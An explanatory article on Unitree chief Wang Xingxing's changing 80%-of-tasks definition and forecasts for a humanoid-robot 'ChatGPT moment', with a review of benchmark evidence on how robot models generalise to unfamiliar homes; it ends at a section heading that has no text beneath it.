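# Wang Xingxing's definition of a ChatGPT moment for humanoid robots: 80 percent of tasks in unfamiliar settings

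## What Wang said, and how the definition and its date have changed

A "ChatGPT moment" is the point at which a technology becomes capable and general enough to spread quickly to ordinary users, as chatbots did after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Wang Xingxing, the founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has tried to define that point in numbers for humanoid robots, which are built roughly like a person. On 20 August 2026, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, Wang said it will come when someone can take a robot to an unfamiliar place, such as a home, and the robot completes about 80% of tasks on spoken or written instruction. He had been giving versions of this definition for a year by then and has given more since, changing the wording and moving the expected date both later and earlier.

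The expression "ChatGPT moment" was in use before people applied it to robots. In 2023, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared ChatGPT to the arrival of the iPhone, and people in the industry began saying "ChatGPT moments" instead of "iPhone moments", according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

Wang, who is 36, spent his last student years building a robot called XDog on a budget of 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. The prize money it won in a Shanghai competition paid for the founding of Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016. For years he refused to make humanoids because he thought they were too hard technically and commercially. He changed his mind after customers began ordering and paying deposits in 2022 for a humanoid that Unitree had not started to design, as he recalled in a speech translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s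 Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025). Unitree is now the world's largest producer of robot dogs and the second-largest of humanoids by shipments, according to industry data cited in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, by Baptista, Park and Chen of Reuters. Wang claims first place in both. Most of Unitree's customers are universities and research institutes, but the public knows the company mainly for robots that dance and do kung fu on Chinese television.

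The World Robot Conference is a trade show with a programme of speeches. The 2026 conference ran from 19 to 23 August and had seven main forums and 71 side events, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). More than 300 exhibitors came from 26 countries. Wang has used the conference two years running to say how far off he thinks the breakthrough is.

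Wang uses two technical terms in nearly everything he says on the subject. *Embodied AI* (Chinese speakers say "embodied intelligence") is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body. *Generalisation* is a robot's ability to apply what it has learned to places, objects or tasks that were not in its training. Wang regards weak generalisation as the main thing holding the industry back, and his definition in effect sets a target for generalisation.

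Engineers are pursuing generalisation with two main kinds of neural network. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. A *world model* predicts what will happen next in a scene, and engineers use the predictions to plan a robot's actions or to train it. *机器人产业最快两三年迎来爆发临界点*, on the same newspaper page as 吴 (2026), reports a talk at the 2026 conference in which Wang He, the founder of the robot maker Galbot, described a trade-off between the two. A VLA can learn only from data that include a record of the matching movements. A world model can learn from huge quantities of video without such a record, but it does not learn from the video how many degrees each of the robot's joints should turn.

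Wang Xingxing has leaned towards world models for some time. In August 2025 he called VLAs simplistic and described an experiment in which Unitree trained a model to generate a video of a robot doing a task, then used the video to control a real robot. A year later he said that Unitree was putting more money and staff into world models than into anything else.

### The speech of 20 August 2026

Much of Wang's speech, "From exhibit to product: the next decade of the humanoid robot industry", was about why the robots are not ready. He said Unitree's robots can do some simple assembly work but are less efficient than people and need more training for each new task. He wanted them to generalise better before any large roll-out. He also said Unitree was "lagging behind" in putting physical AI models to practical use.

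Wang then gave his definition, and the fullest Chinese wording is in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, a report by 高 (2026) for China Science Daily. In that version, the ChatGPT moment of embodied AI has arrived if a robot taken to any unfamiliar environment, such as a home, can complete about 80% of everyday tasks on voice or text instructions. Wang called this the industry's real tipping point. 吴, writing for China Electronics News, has nearly the same sentence, also with "everyday tasks", but mentions only voice instructions and adds the word "autonomously".

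According to the transcript, Wang restated the definition within a few sentences, this time as a robot completing 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar places. The version with one percentage is the *one-part form* here, and the version with two is the *two-part form*. Under the one-part form, the robot may fail at a fifth of the tasks but must reach that level in any unfamiliar place. Under the two-part form, it may also do badly in a fifth of the places. Wang didn't remark on the change, so he probably thinks of the two as the same idea, stated more and less carefully.

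Most readers outside China saw only the one-part version of the definition. Baptista and colleagues quoted Wang as hoping to see a robot enter an unfamiliar household and achieve "approximately 80% of tasks successfully", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, gave the same version for Fortune. Both articles also use "tasks" where the Chinese reports use "everyday tasks". Leaving out "everyday" makes the standard much harder to meet, because the 80% could then apply to anything an owner might ask for.

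Wang estimated that the moment would come in two to three years if things go fast and five to ten if they go slowly. He said the obstacle was a mismatch between AI models and physical robots, which leaves movements off by millimetres or centimetres. He expected the industry to solve it and described a method Unitree was working on, which he calls self-evolution. People set the rules, constraints and tools. An AI agent then searches recent papers and open-source projects and writes control code for a robot. The code runs first in simulation and then on a real robot. AI models and people score the result together, and the agent uses the scores in the next round. Wang likes this method partly because it improves whenever the underlying AI models do, and those improve by the month. He closed by saying that progress would probably be faster than he had estimated.

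Georg Stieler, who heads the automation practice at the robotics consultancy Stieler, told Reuters that Wang was "notably sober" compared with the mood at the conference. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) called the forecast "a spread wide enough to accommodate almost any outcome". Both descriptions seem fair. Wang could easily have left out the ten-year figure, but a range of two to ten years commits him to little.

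### From a bottle of water to two percentages

At the previous year's conference, in August 2025, Wang's definition had no percentage. In the translated speech, the ChatGPT moment comes when a robot can enter an unfamiliar room and, after a simple command, take a bottle of water to someone or tidy up on its own. Wang made the water test a little harder when he talked to reporters at the same event. According to *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025), he said the robot should follow its owner's instruction to smoothly hand the bottle to a particular person sitting among a large group in an unfamiliar environment. In a third version, for the Chinese outlet NetEase, he imagined sending a robot to buy food because he could not find any at the venue.

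Anyone watching could tell whether the robot had done the tasks in these examples, but a company could train a robot to hand over bottles of water and little else.

Wang added the 80% figure to his definition on 5 November 2025 at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, an economic conference held alongside China's import fair. The Global Times reporters 陈, 张 and colleagues (2025) quoted him at length in *【“近”观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活*. He called it "a simple idea" that was "not necessarily accurate". He hoped that some laboratory, at Unitree or anywhere else in the world, would get a robot to do about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar everyday setting from spoken or written instructions.

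Wang then explained that "unfamiliar" means the robot has never seen the place or the objects, and nobody has trained it for the place beforehand. His sample instructions were to fetch a glass of water and to take something to a certain journalist, so he kept the bottle test as an example within the new definition. He also changed what the number measured, from 80% of *tasks* to a *success rate* of about 80%, meaning the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. For example, 80% of tasks could mean that a robot always completes eight chores out of ten and never the other two, while an 80% success rate could mean that it can do all ten but fails at each one time in five.

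Other accounts of the same session differed. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* gives the threshold as about 80% of the tasks assigned to the robot, in an unfamiliar real-world context. China Daily (2025) wrote of 80% success on "unfamiliar tasks", which is a harder test, since a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can still be given a familiar task. The written summary from the organisers, CIIE, mentions only a "high success rate" and gives no figure. The Next Web, looking back in August 2026, attributed the two-part form to the Hongqiao speech, but in the verbatim report Wang used the 80% figure twice, both times for tasks and never for places.

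The two-part form appeared about five weeks later, on 12 December 2025, when the Global Times website published *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来* (纯钧, 2025), a report on an interview Wang had given to state television. He now spoke of a "double 80%", meaning an 80% task success rate in 80% of unfamiliar environments on voice instructions alone. He said a robot does not need to succeed every time for the moment to have come, because the double threshold is enough to show that the technology is general.

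He repeated the two-part form in a speech in March 2026. IT之家's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”有望最快两三年内到来* (2026) later quoted him as speaking first of bringing a robot "to this venue", then of about 80% of unfamiliar settings and about 80% of tasks. Ning's *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’* (2026) reported the two-part form in English the same month as the speech.

The wording has kept changing since then. In July 2026, in Xi'an, Wang dropped the numbers and said that robots would work directly in "most" unfamiliar settings, according to the Guangming Online reporter 任 (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来*. Both forms appeared in August. On 24 September, at a trade expo in Hangzhou, he returned to the two-part form, according to 财联社's *王兴兴发声，事关机器人核心瓶颈* (2026). On 22 October, at Unitree's conference for its business partners, he said the robot had to complete about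 80% of the "main" tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings, as reported in 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026). The most recent statement, from 30 November, keeps the two-part form but drops the word "main", according to 张 (2026), in *王兴兴：未来几年，机器人在家庭场景的落地空间和发展速度，可能会超过其他行业*.

"Everyday" and "main" both narrow the set of tasks, and neither comes with a list. Reporters condensed the speech, so one adjective shouldn't be given too much weight, and Wang may not have meant to loosen the definition in October. Still, anyone testing a robot against the definition has to choose which wording to use.

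The larger change came between August and November 2025, when the definition went from a single errand to a share of all tasks, making the target much harder to reach. At the October 2026 conference, Wang said that robots might be able to tidy a room on instruction by the end of that year or during 2027. Tidying up was one of the two examples in his original definition. If a robot did this in a room it had never seen, the ChatGPT moment would have arrived under the August 2025 wording but could still be a long way off under the current one. Wang had similarly said in September that robots could already carry out a specific job on command the year before, at least in a token way.

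### How the date moved

Press reports of Wang's first forecast, from August 2025, differ on the timing. Bloomberg's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025) gives one to three years, and Liu and Qiao give one to five. zhangxinyue's TMTPost article, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (2025), gives three to five years in the headline and one to three in the text. In the translated speech, Wang said the ChatGPT moment could happen "in 1-3 years if fast, or 3-5 years at most", and each outlet kept a different part of that sentence. He meant 2026 to 2028 if things went well, and 2030 at the latest.

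In November he was more hopeful. He wanted to see the 80% reached "next year or the year after" (2026 or 2027), although he added that much of AI research is a matter of probability and that some teams get lucky. In the same speech he said that robot models were progressing a little more slowly than people had imagined. In the December interview he gave a similar timeframe of one to two years.

CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026), a one-sentence item dated 2 April, reports that Wang expects the moment within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029. The expected date had slipped by about sixteen months in the less than four months since the December interview. The item doesn't explain the change, and the closest thing to an explanation is Wang's remark in November about slow progress.

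In July Wang again forecast two to three years, but reports differ on whether this was his expectation or his best case. In 任's account the moment may come within two to three years, while IT之家 reported two to three years *at the fastest*. IT之家's version fits Wang's August forecast, which kept two to three years as the fast case and added a slow case of five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. Over the spring and summer, then, two to three years went from his expectation to his best case.

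In February, Wang made a separate forecast about commercial use that is easy to confuse with these. TechNode (2026) reported him as saying that large-scale commercial use of robots was three to five years away, and a decade at most. In Wang's scheme, wide use comes after the ChatGPT moment, since factories still have to build the machines and someone has to repair them. Yet the ten-year limit is the same one he gave in August for the moment itself.

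On 12 October 2026, at the opening of the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai, Wang brought his forecast forward, saying that with breakthroughs in models like OpenAI's GPT-6 the turning point could come within a year or two. He added that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might completely solve the remaining problems of embodied AI. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough".

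虎嗅网's *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (2026) explains why GPT-6, a general-purpose model not built for robots, should change the outlook for them. Robot developers commonly used a large general model to interpret a request, split it into steps, and pass a step such as "grasp the cup" to a separate model trained for robot movement. GPT-6 Astra, a version of GPT-6, can also do part of the second model's job. It outputs the next position and orientation of the robot's arm and the state of its gripper, and a lower-level controller turns these into joint movements. If that works well enough, robots gain directly from every improvement in general AI, without waiting for robot makers to collect more data of their own. Wang said Unitree was trying GPT-6 on all kinds of robots and that the results were "actually very good". In the same interview he conceded that both generalisation and efficiency still had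 to improve before large-scale use. The 虎嗅网 article concluded that the tipping point had not yet come.

Ten days later, at the Unitree conference, Wang gave a speech about believing in AI as much as possible. According to the headline of 企业家杂志's report, *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026), physical AI will break through in the next two to three years, a year longer than the "one or two" he gave in Shanghai. Wang may not consider the breakthrough in "physical AI" and "the ChatGPT moment" quite the same event, or he may not distinguish carefully between "one or two" years and "two or three".

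Wang shortened his forecasts again in November. On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, he said that 2027 would very likely be a tipping point for the robot industry or for robot models, according to 每日经济新闻's *宇树王兴兴：明年大概率是机器人行业的临界点* (2026). On 17 November, at an Asia-Pacific business summit in Shenzhen, he said he expected the industry to pass the tipping point soon, according to the summary in 财新网's *宇树科技王兴兴：机器人通用模型很快迎来突破 算力、量产仍有挑战* (2026), which gives no year. On 30 November, at the China Enterprise Forum in Beijing, he said he had very good hope that the two-part form of the definition would be met in 2027 or 2028.

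The table lists the main forecasts and the wording Wang used each time. The calendar years are counted forward from the date of each statement.

| Date and occasion | The milestone as worded | Forecast | Calendar years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, World Robot Conference | Take water to someone, or tidy up, in an unfamiliar room | 1–3 years if fast, 3–5 at most | 2026–2028, or 2030 at the latest | Geopolitechs |
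| 5 November 2025, Hongqiao forum | About 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar everyday setting | Next year or the year after | 2026–2027 | 陈 and colleagues |
| December 2025, state television | 80% task success in 80% of unfamiliar environments | 1–2 years | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | 纯钧 |
| 2 April 2026 (date of report) | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments | Within 2–3 years | By 2028 or 2029 | CGTN |
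| 22 July 2026, Xi'an | Direct work in most unfamiliar settings | 2–3 years, in one report "at the fastest" | 2028–2029 | 任; IT之家 |
| 20 August 2026, World Robot Conference | About 80% of everyday tasks in any unfamiliar place; also the two-part form | 2–3 years at the fastest, 5–10 at the slowest | 2028–2029, or 2031–2036 | 高 |
| 24 September 2026, Hangzhou | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | The next few years | No year given | 财联社 |
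| 12 October 2026, Shanghai | Two-part form | 1–2 years | 2027–2028 | China Daily |
| 22 October 2026, Unitree's conference | About 80% of the main tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings | 2–3 years for "physical AI" | 2028–2029 | 财经网; 企业家杂志 |
| 4 November 2026, Wuzhen | A "tipping point", no percentage | Very likely next year | 2027 | 每日经济新闻 |
| 30 November 2026, Beijing | 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings | Next year or the year after | 2027–2028 | 张 |

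The expected date therefore came closer in late 2025, moved away between December and August, and has come closer again since October. Over the whole period it has mostly receded. In November 2025 Wang hoped for 2026 or 2027, and in November 2026 he hoped for 2027 or 2028. 2026 is now almost over. At Hongqiao he had imagined someone putting a humanoid into a completely new place "by this time next year". A year later, he told the Beijing forum that robots could not yet go into any home and start work, and still needed training for new settings.

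One slipped year is weak evidence against Wang's forecasting. His Hongqiao forecast could still come true in 2027, and he based the October revision on a development that is at least specific and that others can check, a new model that can steer a robot arm. The record suggests that his estimates closely follow recent news. He has changed the outlook by a year or more within a few months, in both directions, so any single estimate means little without the date he made it.

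### Wang's stake in the forecast

Wang also has a financial interest in his forecast. Unitree's shares began trading on the Shanghai exchange's technology-focused STAR Market on 19 August 2026, the day before the speech. Unitree was the first humanoid robot maker to list on the mainland Chinese share market, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and its shares opened at 1,100 yuan. The company had raised $900 million at a valuation of $9 billion. The shares closed the first day up 460%, and at one stage the market valued Unitree at $66 billion. They fell on the day of the speech, by 11% according to Reuters and by about 19% according to the later report by Quiroz-Gutierrez.

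Preparations for the listing had begun in July 2025, so Wang made every forecast in the table while either preparing to sell shares to the public or running a listed company. He pushed the moment back in the spring, before the listing, and raised the ten-year case in front of the whole industry on the company's second day of trading. This timing does not fit well with the suspicion that a founder in his position would promise the breakthrough early. A founder who has just taken investors' money also has a reason to be cautious, since a missed promise would do more harm than before.

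The suspicion is stronger for the autumn forecasts. Wang began giving shorter forecasts less than two months after the listing, including one at a conference Unitree held for its business partners. A belief that the breakthrough is near also helps sell robots to universities and research institutes, which buy them largely to work on the unsolved problem. None of this shows that Wang's optimism about GPT-6 is insincere. But his dates so far have been for the industry as a whole, and at Hongqiao he said that another company's laboratory might achieve the breakthrough first. The Next Web noted that, as of August 2026, Unitree had published no target date for the household robot he describes.

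## What makes a setting unfamiliar, and why robots fail there

Wang explained at Hongqiao that by "unfamiliar" he means that both the place and the objects are new to the robot. A home can also have unfamiliar lighting and people and pets moving about, and its residents phrase requests in their own words and may ask for tasks the robot has never practised. Current robots handle some of these differences well and others very badly.

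Researchers call a test *zero-shot* when no one has collected data or trained the robot for whatever is new in it. The term is informative only if the tester also says what is new, because a robot tested zero-shot in an unfamiliar home may still have practised the chore thousands of times.

### Clearing a table in someone else's home

Suppose a company trains a robot to clear a table in its laboratory, then takes it to a house. For the training, operators cleared the laboratory table by remote control a few hundred times, and a neural network learned to produce similar movements from similar camera images. In the laboratory, the robot almost always carries every plate and cup to the sink.

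A robot may fail in a new building because the layout is different. If the sink in the laboratory was always two metres to the left of the table, the network may have learned to turn left, which does not help when the sink is in the next room. Small differences in furniture can also make the robot fail. If the table is five centimetres lower than the one in training, a gripper that closes at the learned height closes above the object.

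Objects can differ in ways a camera picks up and in ways it doesn't. A wine glass is transparent, which makes it hard to make out, and it breaks under a grip that would suit a mug. A full jug can look like an empty one but needs a much firmer hold. Lighting changes only the image, but low sun on a polished table can produce bright patches that never appeared in the training data.

In the laboratory nothing moved unless the robot moved it, but at home people and pets change the scene while the robot is working. Someone may still be eating, or may reach for the glass the robot is reaching for.

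The request can also be unfamiliar. The operators always used the command "clear the table", but the owner says "get rid of all this, but leave my coffee", and the robot has to work out what "all this" covers and which cup holds the coffee. The owner may also want the leftovers scraped into a box and put in the fridge first. If the robot has never scraped a plate, that is a new task, and knowing the room perfectly would not help.

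### Which changes cost most

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts such changes into three types by comparing each altered task with a base task. A change is visual if it alters the camera image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be of more than one type.

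If the base task is "put carrot on plate", changing the plate's colour is a purely visual change. Rewording the instruction as "put the orange object on the plate" is purely semantic, because the scene and the correct movement stay the same. Using a heavier carrot that looks the same is purely behavioural. Moving the carrot changes both the image and the movement, and replacing it with a courgette changes the image, the instruction and the movement. The ★-Gen taxonomy divides the possible combinations into 22 narrower types, called axes.

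Most of the problems in the table-clearing example fit somewhere in ★-Gen, which covers the differences between table tops well. People and pets don't fit, because no axis covers a scene that changes by itself. The route to a sink in another room doesn't fit either, because the taxonomy deals with short tasks in front of the robot.

Gao and colleagues then tested three openly available vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a real robot arm in a copy of a sink scene from a public dataset. Each model attempted four base tasks and 55 altered versions five times each, for 885 attempts in total. The models struggled on most axes. They generally did better with purely visual changes than with changes that required a new movement, though a new camera angle was also hard. They were mostly weak on changes to the instruction, even though each contains a language model.

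More training data helped in some respects. A version of one model trained on a much larger mix of robot data averaged 48% on changes that were both visual and behavioural, against 22% for another version. But the larger mix did not significantly improve results with new camera angles, objects of a different shape, or references such as "the object in the sink". With a larger language model, the average on semantic changes was 35% rather than 18%, but this difference could be due to chance.

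Five attempts per condition is few, and the most detailed numbers come from simulation, where attempts are easy to repeat. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered one aspect of the scene at a time in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The ten models tested completed between 76.5% and 97.6% of the original tasks. On average, their success rate fell by 62 percentage points when the external camera was moved, 60 when the arm's starting pose changed, 40 with blur and other image noise, 30 with rearranged or added objects, 30 with different lighting, 25 with rewritten instructions, and 23 with new surfaces in the background. One of the better models, π0, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when only the arm's starting pose changed.

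Moving a camera does more damage than rewriting the instruction. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) suggests this is because changing the camera or starting pose alters the geometry that links what the robot sees to how it must move. Many models express movements in fixed room coordinates, so reaching for the same cup can require quite different numbers after a change of viewpoint or pose, but not after a change of lighting.

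For a humanoid, the result on starting pose probably matters more than the result on cameras. Its main cameras move with its body, so they stay in roughly the same position relative to its arms. But when it walks up to an unfamiliar table, it will never stop at exactly the distance and angle it had in training.

The small drop in success when instructions were reworded is misleading, because the models were largely ignoring the words. Fei and colleagues gave one model, OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction at all, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in view, success dropped almost to zero. The models tended to carry out the original task anyway, because they had learned what people usually do in that scene. Several models also performed well with extra objects on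 the table but failed when the target was placed somewhere else, which suggests that they had memorised its position.

Wang's definition depends on spoken or written instructions, so this is a serious weakness. A benchmark scene often has only one sensible task, but a kitchen has dozens, and the robot can learn which one to do only from the owner's instructions.

Newer models do much better. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus for two of the models that Fei and colleagues tested and two from 2026: MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, and the model that *ΔWAM* describes.

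| What changed | π0 (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | MCF-Proto (%) | ΔWAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 82.1 | 58.4 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Background surfaces | 78.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 |

Progress is uneven. ΔWAM handles changes in starting pose almost perfectly but is the worst of the four at changes in object layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) puts π0.5, a more recent Physical Intelligence model, at 84.6% overall, but the paper's own new model scores only 9.8% when the camera moves. *RoboSeed* (October 2026) reports a model that completes 96.75% of the original tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones. Its scores are again lowest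 when the starting pose or camera viewpoint changes.

That last figure is close to Wang's 80%, but it is poor evidence that a robot is ready for an unfamiliar home, because each altered task contains only one kind of change and a new home changes nearly everything at once. MCF-Proto averages 82% over the seven kinds of change, counting image noise. If the changes affected it independently, its success rate with all seven together would be the product of the seven rates, or about 23%. The real rate could be higher, since one skill may deal with several changes, or lower, if the changes make each other worse.

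### Physical Intelligence's tests in new homes

Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for many types of robot, tested its April 2025 model, π0.5, in homes that were absent from the training data. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, describe tests with two types of wheeled robot, each with two arms, simple two-fingered grippers and four cameras. Neither robot is a humanoid, so the tests do not cover walking.

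The company trained the model on about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including robot arms fixed in place in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned images and questions from the web. At run time, the model first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements to carry it out.

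The researchers tested the robots in three real homes and in a set of mock kitchens and bedrooms. The training data didn't include these rooms or their contents, but it did include all four tasks the researchers scored: putting dishes in the sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed.

The team gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. For the dishes, the robot earned one point for each of four items it picked up and one for each it placed in the sink, so handling two of the four scored 50%. Under Wang's definition, that attempt would presumably be a failure. The team ran ten attempts per task and left out those it had to cancel because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes, though an owner would count a breakdown halfway through the dishes as a failure.

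Black and colleagues report that, under these rules, π0.5 consistently succeeded at the drawer, laundry and dish tasks in the real homes, where many attempts took two to five minutes. Its scores in the mock rooms predicted its scores in the real ones fairly well.

In the more informative experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They kept the amount of data the same so that only its variety changed. Average scores on the four tasks generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes themselves.

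So for these chores, whether a home was unfamiliar hardly mattered once the model had been trained on about a hundred others. The two models still made mistakes, but few were due to the home being unfamiliar. Broad training was still necessary, since a model trained on data from the test homes, but none from the web or other robots, did significantly worse than the full version.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports a separate test in which the robot was told to pick one named object out of five in an unfamiliar kitchen and put it in a drawer or sink. The researchers placed the target further away than the other objects, so that a robot ignoring the instruction would pick correctly only about 20% of the time. The robot succeeded in 83% of attempts with kinds of object it had seen in training and 94% with new kinds, such as a funnel and safety goggles. The new objects only went into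 the drawer, while the 83% covers both drawer and sink, so the higher rate doesn't show that new objects are easier.

When the company removed the web data from training, the success rate with new kinds of object fell from 94% to 74%, but the rate with known kinds barely changed. Without the data from fixed robot arms in many other homes, the success rate fell to 31% for new kinds and 57% for known ones. The model seems to learn what a funnel is mostly from the web, and how to handle objects in unfamiliar rooms from the data robots collected in many homes.

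Black and colleagues also list cases where π0.5 still fails. It struggled with unfamiliar handles on some drawers and with some cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. The robot's arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times instead of continuing the task. It could follow only fairly simple requests and had little memory, which makes work across several rooms difficult.

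Physical Intelligence has since worked on several of these problems. It lists a method from November 2025 that lets its models improve through practice, and a memory system from March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes. The most important addition for Wang's definition is π0.7, from April 2026, which can do some tasks that are new to it.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, though the company had collected no demonstrations of cooking with one. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company trained the system's instruction-writing component to do the coaching, and the robot could then work from a single request. A person still had to teach it the task, but without demonstrating the movements.

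The company says π0.7 succeeds more than 90% of the time on many tasks it was trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on tasks that are new to it or to the particular robot. New tasks have thus become a bigger obstacle than new homes. In October 2026 the company began offering its models to outside developers, who can upload their own data and fine-tune the model for their robots, so customers evidently still expect to do some training themselves.

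### Wang's explanation

Wang describes the same fragility that these tests show. He says a robot with enough training can succeed almost 100% of the time in a fixed scene, but its success rate falls sharply when the scene changes slightly.

Wang explains these failures by comparing robots with language models. A language model receives exactly the characters the user typed, and its output is also transmitted without loss. A robot's cameras and joint sensors measure the world imperfectly, and its motors never move the arm exactly as far as the model specified.

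This is usually harmless, because an arm that is half a centimetre off in mid-air will still get to the table. It matters in the last centimetres or millimetres, when the fingers have to close on the rim of a plate. A person would feel the mistake and correct it, but robots have poor touch feedback. In his Hangzhou speech of September 2026, Wang said that whoever solves this mismatch between AI models and the physical world will have solved robots completely, as 财联社 reported.

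Some of the evidence supports him. A close view of the last few centimetres evidently helps a lot. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with a camera on the arm's wrist succeeded 59.7% of the time when the external camera moved, against 16.8% for a version without a wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks.

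Wang's account doesn't fully explain why *unfamiliar* settings are hard, though. The sensors and motors are just as inaccurate in a familiar scene, where he says the robot almost never fails, so something else must change when the robot moves to a new place. Most likely, training teaches the model to compensate for errors in one particular scene, and that compensation doesn't carry over to others. This would support his argument, but the main problem would then be weak generalisation, with uncorrected millimetre errors as one symptom.

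LIBERO-Plus supports the same conclusion. It runs in simulation, where a real robot's motors and sensors play no part, and the models still fail. When a model asked for the tomato sauce picks up the soup, it is several centimetres off because it went to the wrong tin, an error that better touch sensors would not fix.

Another common explanation is a lack of suitable data. Physical Intelligence wrote in its account of π0.5 that the scarcity of diverse robot data makes generalisation even harder. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* likewise expects larger and more varied datasets to reduce its model's trouble with objects in new positions. The experiments with 3 to 104 locations strongly support this explanation, because scores rose with variety even though the amount of data stayed constant. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest a limit to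 what more data can do, since their larger dataset made no significant difference to performance with new camera angles or object shapes. The dataset may have contained the wrong variety, or the models may need a better way of representing space.

Weak hands are a third possible cause. Wang's complaint about touch is partly about hardware, and the cabinets that π0.5 could not open are a clear example of a hardware problem. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence disagree, arguing in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, rather than the hardware, has held robotics back.

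One way to tell whether the hardware or the model is at fault is to let a skilled person control the robot. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the hardware is good enough. Physical Intelligence ran this test with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry-folding data. Operators who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded about 81% of the time, and the model, π0.7, succeeded 80% of the time. Practice would probably have helped the operators, so the hardware doesn't explain all their failures, but it surely explains some, since the company itself calls the arms hard to control and the grippers relatively imprecise.

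Each side's view also suits its business. Physical Intelligence sells models and considers hardware the smaller problem, while Wang sells robots and wants better models. On present evidence, the variety of the training data best explains how well robots handle new rooms and new objects. Wang's account is more convincing for tasks that need delicate contact, which are hard for robots everywhere and get harder where the corrections the model has learned no longer apply.

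### The remedies Wang proposes

Wang's first remedy is to train on video of people together with data from robots. People have filmed chores in far more homes than any robot company could visit, so this video could supply the variety that mattered so much for π0.5. Physical Intelligence already includes human video in the training of π0.7, and in December 2025 it published work on how skills begin to transfer from such video to robots as models grow. But video doesn't record how hard a person grips. It can help a robot learn where to take hold of an unfamiliar jug, but it is much less useful for the last few millimetres, where Wang locates the problem.

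He also wants better world models. In principle, a robot that can predict what its movement will do in a strange kitchen doesn't need to have made that movement there before. π0.7 uses a small world model to generate a picture of what the scene should look like after the next step, which the robot then tries to bring about. ΔWAM combines prediction and action in one model. It scored 96.2% with new starting poses, 6.5 points above its best competitor, but with new camera angles it was 14.9 points behind the best. Its developers conclude that their method doesn't by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects, both of which a robot would face in a strange kitchen.

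The third remedy is the self-evolution loop, in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites and tests a robot's control code. This fits his diagnosis well, because if the model and machine are mismatched, repeated trials on the machine should reveal the mismatch and let the agent correct for it.

The loop's results depend on where the trials take place. An agent that improves its code using scores from one laboratory will get better at working in that laboratory, which is how robots came to succeed almost every time in one scene and fail in the next. Simulation can provide variety cheaply, and LIBERO-Plus alone has 10,030 altered tasks. But simulated plates and drawers only approximate real ones, least accurately in friction and contact. To produce a robot that works anywhere, Unitree would need to regularly score real robots in places the agent has not used for tuning. That is slow and expensive,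 and AI agents can't speed it up much.

### What a test must state before it calls a home unfamiliar

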